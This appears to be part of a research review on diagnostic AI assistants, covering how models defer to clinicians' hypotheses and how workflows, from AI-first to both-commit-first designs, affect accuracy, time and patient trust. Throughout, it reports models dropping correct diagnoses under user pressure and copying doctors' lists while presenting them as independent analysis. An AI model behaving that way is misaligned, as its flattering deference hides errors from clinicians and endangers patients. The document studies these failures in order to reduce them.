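Leaving a model's first answer visible can make the model less likely to change it, whether or not the answer is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The models also gave opposing advice more weight than its stated accuracy justified.

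Leaving the first answer in the conversation is therefore weak protection against the model changing it, and it matters more that the clinician can see that answer. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, models dropped many correct diagnoses even though their earlier replies were still in the conversation.

#### Requiring a finding for each change

The clinician could reveal the hypothesis with an instruction like this:

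> Another possibility is a heart attack. Do not rewrite your list. For each diagnosis you would now add, remove or move, quote the finding that justifies the change and say whether it was in my first message. Then give the strongest finding against the change.

If the clinician has added a new finding, such as an earlier scan that showed a normal aorta, the model can cite it. If the model quotes only findings from the first message, the clinician knows that it has reinterpreted the same evidence. That may still be legitimate, because a colleague can point out something the model overlooked.

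Xiao and colleagues ran the closest test, using a system prompt that puts evidence above compliance with the user. They report that the prompt made models less likely to abandon correct answers, but it did not require a quotation for each change. Quotations alone may not be enough, because many of the wrong arguments in the test by Lopez and colleagues gave reasons consistent with the case, and these arguments often succeeded. A model can always quote the raised troponin to favour a heart attack, so the instruction above also requires a finding against the change.

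#### Comparing the lists in a fresh session

A new session contains no record of which answer the model gave earlier or of any objection from the clinician. The clinician or the software gives the model the original findings and the two lists, labelled only A and B, and asks which findings would decide between them.

The evidence for using a fresh session is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that models found more errors when they reviewed work in a new session than when they reviewed it repeatedly in the session that had produced it. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data, which cover 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, and found no significant advantage over a single review in the original session. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the single review 27.1% (p = 0.26), on a measure that combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its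 reports are right. Neither study concerned diagnosis or a user with an opinion, so a fresh session might help more when the user's opinion could sway the model.

The evidence for removing the labels is somewhat better. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues named both the correct and the wrong diagnosis and varied how many of five clinicians supported each. They also varied the order of the diagnoses so that neither benefited from coming first.

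| Model | Only the wrong diagnosis named | Both named, no votes | One of five clinicians supports the correct one | Four of five support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.4% | 82.9% | 62.4% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% | 55.7% |
| Med42-8B | 9.8% | 66.1% | 20.1% | 91.6% |

All three models did better when they were given both diagnoses without vote counts than when they were given only the wrong one. Adding that four of five clinicians favoured the wrong diagnosis removed most of the gain. This suggests giving the fresh session both lists without saying who wrote them or how many people agree with each.

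The gain partly reflects an easier task, since one of the two named diagnoses was always correct. Choosing between them at random would give 50%, almost exactly what Qwen3-4B achieved. In practice, both diagnoses may be wrong, and a model that has to choose between them may never generate a third.

#### Leaving the comparison to people

The clinician can also stop consulting the model after its blind answer and compare its list with their own. The model then can't change its answer under pressure, but the clinician has to recognise when the model is right. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who made their own diagnosis before reviewing an AI's suggestions sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

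Ignoring good advice may be the more common mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of human decisions, including four medical ones on skin cancer and colonoscopy. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

They compared this with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. They calculated the procedure's accuracy from judgments that people had already made. In all ten collections, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

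The procedure works because the second person has no first answer to defend. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so the AI has to be right in more than about 53% of cases for the procedure to help on balance. In these collections, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

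It also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, and many emergency departments could not spare one at night. A fixed scoring rule doesn't need a second person. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) merges ranked lists by giving each diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then adding the points and keeping the top five. Suppose the model lists dissection, heart attack and a clot in the lungs, and the clinician lists heart attack, angina and pericarditis. Heart attack scores 1.5, dissection 1, angina 0.5, and a clot in the lungs and pericarditis 0.33 each.

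With two lists, any diagnosis that either side ranked first stays in the top three under this rule, because at most three diagnoses can score 1 point or more. The study merged lists from different models, so the rule remains untested for merging a clinician's list with a model's. The rule also gives both lists equal weight, even if one is more reliable, and doesn't account for how dangerous each disease is.

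That last problem also affects the tie-breaking procedure. The studies by Berger and colleagues involved questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, where one answer had to be picked. If a second doctor favors the heart attack diagnosis, the vote is settled, but the man may still have a dissection. Because heparin could make a dissection fatal, the disagreement is itself a reason to scan before treating.

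## Effects on clinicians' accuracy, time and workload

Most of the results so far come from scoring a model's answers with no clinician involved. A better list of diagnoses doesn't help the patient if the clinician ignores it, has no time to read it or copies a mistake from it. The best evidence on what clinicians do with such a list comes from the randomized trial by Everett and colleagues. Transcripts from that trial also gave the first sign that GPT-4 was copying doctors' diagnoses.

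### The trial and its main results

Everett and colleagues enrolled 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were residents (doctors still in specialist training). Each had an hour to work through up to six unpublished vignettes based on real patients. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer without knowing where it came from, out of 19 points, including four for the final diagnosis and next steps.

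In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the customised GPT-4 and read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's response and decided whether to revise. The system also produced a table combining the doctor's diagnoses with the model's, with a critique of each.

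| Condition | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors who used only conventional resources. The estimated gain was 9.9 points with AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15.0) and 6.8 points with AI second (4.0 to 9.6).

The first row of the table gives the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the model. The 6.8-point gain therefore compares the same doctors before and after, and some of it may come from taking a second look at the case, since no group revised its answers without AI. The 9.9-point gain compares different doctors, and nobody measured the AI-first group's unaided accuracy. If that group was somewhat stronger to begin with, consulting the model first would look better than it is.

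Overall scores were 3.0 points higher when the AI came first (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the difference was not significant. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one that matters to patients.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026), or about a third of a point on the four-point scale. These decisions affect the patient most directly but make up only about a fifth of the total score, which helps explain why the overall difference was small. Because this was one of several secondary comparisons, the result justifies little more than running a larger trial.

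The paper reports an average score of 87% for the AI alone. The 90% in the abstract appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. The other scores in the abstract are averages, so 87% is the right comparison. On average, the AI alone scored 2 to 5 points higher than the doctors who used it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI's average is based on only 30 responses, five for each vignette. The model also listed seven next steps without ranking them, and the researchers counted the first three, so its score might have been different if it had chosen its best three.

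In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which used the same vignettes and scoring, doctors with an ordinary chatbot did not do significantly better than doctors without one. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to their customised system. The system may explain it, but the two trials also recruited different doctors. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

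### When the advice made decisions worse

The AI-second group recorded answers before and after seeing the model's advice. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), by a single point in 11 of them. The number of perfect scores on these decisions rose from 61 to 88.

That is good on average, with about four improvements for every decline. But points lost on a test are a poor measure of the danger to a patient, because switching from a scan to heparin could lose no more points than leaving out a useful blood test. There is no equivalent figure for the AI-first group, because its doctors recorded nothing before they read the model's analysis. Nobody can tell how often reading it led them to abandon a better answer.

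In both groups, at least 96% of doctors agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential. In the AI-second group, much of this confidence may have been unjustified, because the model had seen the doctors' lists of diagnoses and often repeated them.

### Who was blind to whom

When the AI went first in the trial, the model answered without being given the doctor's view, but the doctor read the model's list before writing down an opinion. In the other order, the doctor answered independently, but the model was given the doctor's view before answering.

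| Arrangement | Model answers before seeing the clinician's view | Clinician answers before seeing the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Yes | No |
| AI second | No, though told to reason independently | Yes |
| Both commit independently | Yes | Yes |

The doctor and the model were meant to analyse each case independently, and the system prompt instructed the model to do so. The post hoc check of 58 encounters, described earlier, suggests that the model's analysis wasn't independent in the AI-second group. Its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of those encounters, compared with 3% when the model went first. The 82% score therefore comes from doctors who received a second opinion partly based on their own, and doesn't show how well they would have done with an independent one.

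Some doctors may have tried the arrangement in the last row by accident. Six of the 43 in the AI-second group did not follow the instructions in every case, and one of the mistakes was to paste only the vignette into the model. A doctor who did this had already written an answer, and the model produced its own without seeing it. Everett and colleagues kept these cases in the AI-second group and did not report their scores separately, though there would be too few to learn much from.

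### How clinicians anchor on the model

A doctor who reads the model's list first may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. For the man with chest pain, reading the blind list first helps if it starts with dissection. But if it starts with a heart attack, a doctor who might otherwise have noticed the difference in blood pressure between the man's arms could accept the list and start heparin, which is dangerous in a dissection.

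In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how much bad advice harms doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors took part and about 70% of them consulted the model.

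Doctors who were offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those offered accurate advice, according to Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other cases, the loss in those three was about 23 points. In one of those three, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered advice suggested the nerve disease ALS and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

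Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough. Explaining the AI's predictions may not be enough either. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which the accuracy of 457 American clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

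Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software. Seugling, summarising what seems to be the same article, says its central argument is that a clinician's errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out.

How often a clinician and a model both miss a diagnosis depends on how independent their opinions are. Suppose the clinician misses it in 25% of cases and the model in 15%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it in 0.25 × 0.15, or just under 4% of cases. If the model is shown the clinician's list of diagnoses, and its miss rate rises to 40% when that list is wrong, both miss it in 10%. These rates are invented for illustration. The same arithmetic applies when a clinician copies the model.

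Having the assistant answer second might also matter for doctors in training, who need practice at working out a diagnosis. Bihorac cites a preprint by Fan and colleagues in which fourth-year medical students in China attempted one difficult case, a week after AI access ended. Among students whose tool had asked them to explain their reasoning and given no answers, 24.6% reached the correct diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could request answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. Working alone before seeing an answer may therefore not be the best training, although a single case is weak evidence.

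### An arrangement in which both commit first

Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool ask the seller for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. In daily use, the software could work like this:

1. The clinician enters the findings, without a suspected diagnosis.
2. The software sends them to the model, saves the answer and keeps it hidden.
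3. The clinician enters a ranked differential and the planned next steps, which the software locks.
4. The software shows both lists and marks which diagnoses appear on only one.
5. The clinician makes a decision and writes a line about any important disagreement.

In the chest pain case, the screen would show that the clinician had planned to give heparin for a heart attack, while the model had ranked dissection first. The clinician would also have a record of what they thought before reading the model's list.

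The clinician has to write down their own list before reading the model's answer, which is extra work compared with asking the model first. It adds hardly any work compared with the trial's AI-second order, in which doctors already wrote their answers first. The model can run while the clinician is thinking, which hides some of the delay from longer reasoning or repeated runs. The clinician will still notice the wait in an emergency, and the software should let them skip step 3 when a patient is deteriorating.

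The closest test of this arrangement had a discouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half classified each recording, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers fixed the AI's reliability in advance, so in the second group the participant's first answer and the AI's recommendation were independent of each other.

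The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' final accuracy fell from 81.5% to 58.3%. Those who made an independent judgment first did no better overall, and in the last block they did worse, at 52.1% compared with 64.6%.

The judge-first group's unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so they were giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their first judgments still fell, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI. When asked directly whether the system had changed, only 37.5% of all participants said it had become less reliable.

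This was a harsh test, because few hospital systems will go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases. The participants also received only a one-word recommendation, whereas a language model that cites the blood pressure in each arm gives the clinician findings to check. In the last block, the researchers mismatched the sound and its picture on the screen, which may have caused some of the errors. Even so, the experiment shows that two independent answers are not enough if the clinician defers to the machine whenever the answers differ.

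### Time, double entry and missed steps

Cases took an average of 631 seconds with AI first and 688 seconds with AI second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). After Everett and colleagues excluded the six doctors in the AI-second group who had not followed the instructions, that group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was significant (p = 0.016). They made this comparison after the trial, and excluding people from only one group weakens the randomization. But doctors who skip steps probably finish sooner, so 723 seconds may be the better estimate of how long the full procedure takes.

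On these figures, a clinician who commits first spends about a minute and a half more on each case, or half an hour over 20 cases. The trial doesn't show how much time AI adds compared with ordinary practice, because the researchers report no separate time for the unaided part. The doctors also received each case already written up. In a clinic, someone has to type the findings or extract them from the record, then enter the clinician's list separately to keep it from the model.

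Extra steps are easy to skip. All six doctors who departed from the instructions were in the AI-second group, where they made up 14% of participants. They had watched a live demonstration and could ask a facilitator for help, which a doctor on a night shift can't do. In Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researcher Mihir Kelshiker says that some practices in a British trial used the stethoscopes less over time because they added steps to routine care and did not connect well with the practices' record systems.

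The model also failed to display the combined table in 10% of AI-second cases, which left those doctors to find the disagreements themselves. Ordinary software can avoid this by building the table from the two saved lists instead of relying on the model to do it. Errors in the model's account of the case are harder to catch with software. One doctor noticed that the model had said the patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold, and the model corrected itself when told.

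Clinicians may not ask the model follow-up questions. A third of the AI-second group (14 of 43) typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. All 14 still changed their answers after reading the model's response. A safeguard that works only when the clinician questions the model would not have reached them, so the model should include contrary evidence in its first answer.

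### The work of resolving disagreements

An independent model will disagree with the clinician more often than one that copies the clinician's diagnosis. Suppose the clinician's leading diagnosis is right in 75% of cases and the blind model's in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The model will be right and the clinician wrong in 20% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 15%. At three minutes each, these disagreements would take 105 minutes per 100 patients. A model that copied the clinician would save much of this time, but it would also repeat the clinician's error in some of the 20 cases where it could have helped.

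Some disagreements will take far longer than three minutes to resolve. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi et al., 2026) surveyed about 60 cardiologists on what they would do if an AI contradicted their judgment about whether a patient had coronary artery disease. The most common response was to order more tests, and many would seek a second opinion or review the patient's records. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding the AI, and those with more confidence in AI tools set a higher threshold.

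These are answers to a questionnaire, and cardiologists may act differently in a busy clinic. If they do act this way, each false alarm from the model could lead to a test and take up a colleague's time. A hospital could reduce this burden by requiring a response only when the two lists differ about a dangerous condition or a risky treatment, and just displaying the other differences, though nobody has tested this rule.

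### Patients who learn of a disagreement

An AI assistant's disagreement with a doctor may also affect how the patient sees the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports an experiment led by Penn State researchers. In it, 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. Participants found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed, and when it disagreed they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier.

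Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. No real doctor took part, and the session dealt with everyday stress rather than a disputed diagnosis. The researchers measured impressions, so the results don't show whether patients would refuse treatment or change doctors. It also isn't always bad for a patient to see uncertainty. For example, a man who might have a heart attack or a dissection ought to know that his doctors are unsure.

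The order of opinions can affect trust even when the patient doesn't know whether the AI agreed. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the decision averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. In the second, with 570 people, there was a similar difference if the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not if the doctor had assessed the images first.

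Neither experiment found a significant difference in willingness to follow the doctor's advice, so the lower trust may have little practical effect. Still, the results support having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first and telling patients that they did. The Penn State researchers suggest presenting a disagreement as worth exploring and explaining why it may have arisen. In the chest pain case, the doctor might say, "I suspect a heart attack, but one of the tools I use has raised another possibility, and I want a scan to rule it out before we start treatment."

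### Benefits and costs side by side

The table lists the measured effects of each remedy, including those from earlier sections. The studies used different cases, models and measures, so the sizes of the benefits cannot be compared across rows. Only the last three rows come from tests in which people made the final decision.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost or drawback | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
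| Ask before revealing the hypothesis | Avoids the whole loss from a wrong hypothesis (10.4 points of inclusion for GPT-5 without reasoning) | Gives up the gain from a right one (20.3 points for the same model, partly copying) | Lopez and colleagues |
| Show the hypothesis but ask for independent reasoning | Not measured against leaving the instruction out | Copied diagnoses look like independent agreement | Lopez and colleagues; Everett and colleagues |
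| Rewrite the patient's message | Share of plausible diagnoses rose by 1.6 to 9.8 points; effect on deference unknown | Coverage of highly likely diagnoses fell by 12.8 to 23.5 points | Li and colleagues |
| Pass the conversation to a second model | Gap between neutral and convinced patients shrank by 21% to 62% in five of six pairings | Gap grew by 3.9 points in the sixth; a second model to pay for | Zuo and colleagues |
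| Warn the model about the patient's bias | Recovered share from −36% to 26% | Almost free, but lowered accuracy in two of six models | Zuo and colleagues |
| Say that the clinician is unsure or inexperienced | Removed the loss of inclusion in all three models | Improved the ranking clearly in only one; the statement may be false | Lopez and colleagues |
| Ask the model to consider all relevant aspects | Recovered share from 11% to 56% | Possibly longer lists and more tests, which nobody measured | Zuo and colleagues |
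| Add a challenger or critic | Changes from −13.0 to +15.9 points | Extra calls; can overturn correct answers | Wang, Lu and Lv, each with colleagues |
| Keep only next steps that most of 20 runs recommend | Removed 83.5% of the potentially fatal steps that models had repeated | 20 calls; also removed 20.5% of helpful steps | Lopez and colleagues |
| Compare runs with and without the hypothesis | Reveals influence on the answer; effect on accuracy unknown | 40 to 60 calls; false alarms | No test on individual patients |
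| Let the model reason for longer | GPT-5's loss of inclusion fell from 10.4 to 1.7 points | Slower answers; corrigibility fell from 86.4% to 26.3% | Lopez and colleagues |
| Clinician reads a blind AI answer first | Score of 85%, compared with 75% for conventional resources | Clinician may anchor on the AI; no record of their unaided view | Everett and colleagues |
| Clinician answers first, then shows the answer to the AI | Score rose from 75% to 82% | 57 to 92 seconds more per case than AI first; decisions worsened in 8% of cases | Everett and colleagues |
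| Both answer before either sees the other's view | No overall gain with a failing heart-sound AI; untested with a language model | A separate entry by the clinician; more disagreements to resolve | Schlicker and colleagues |
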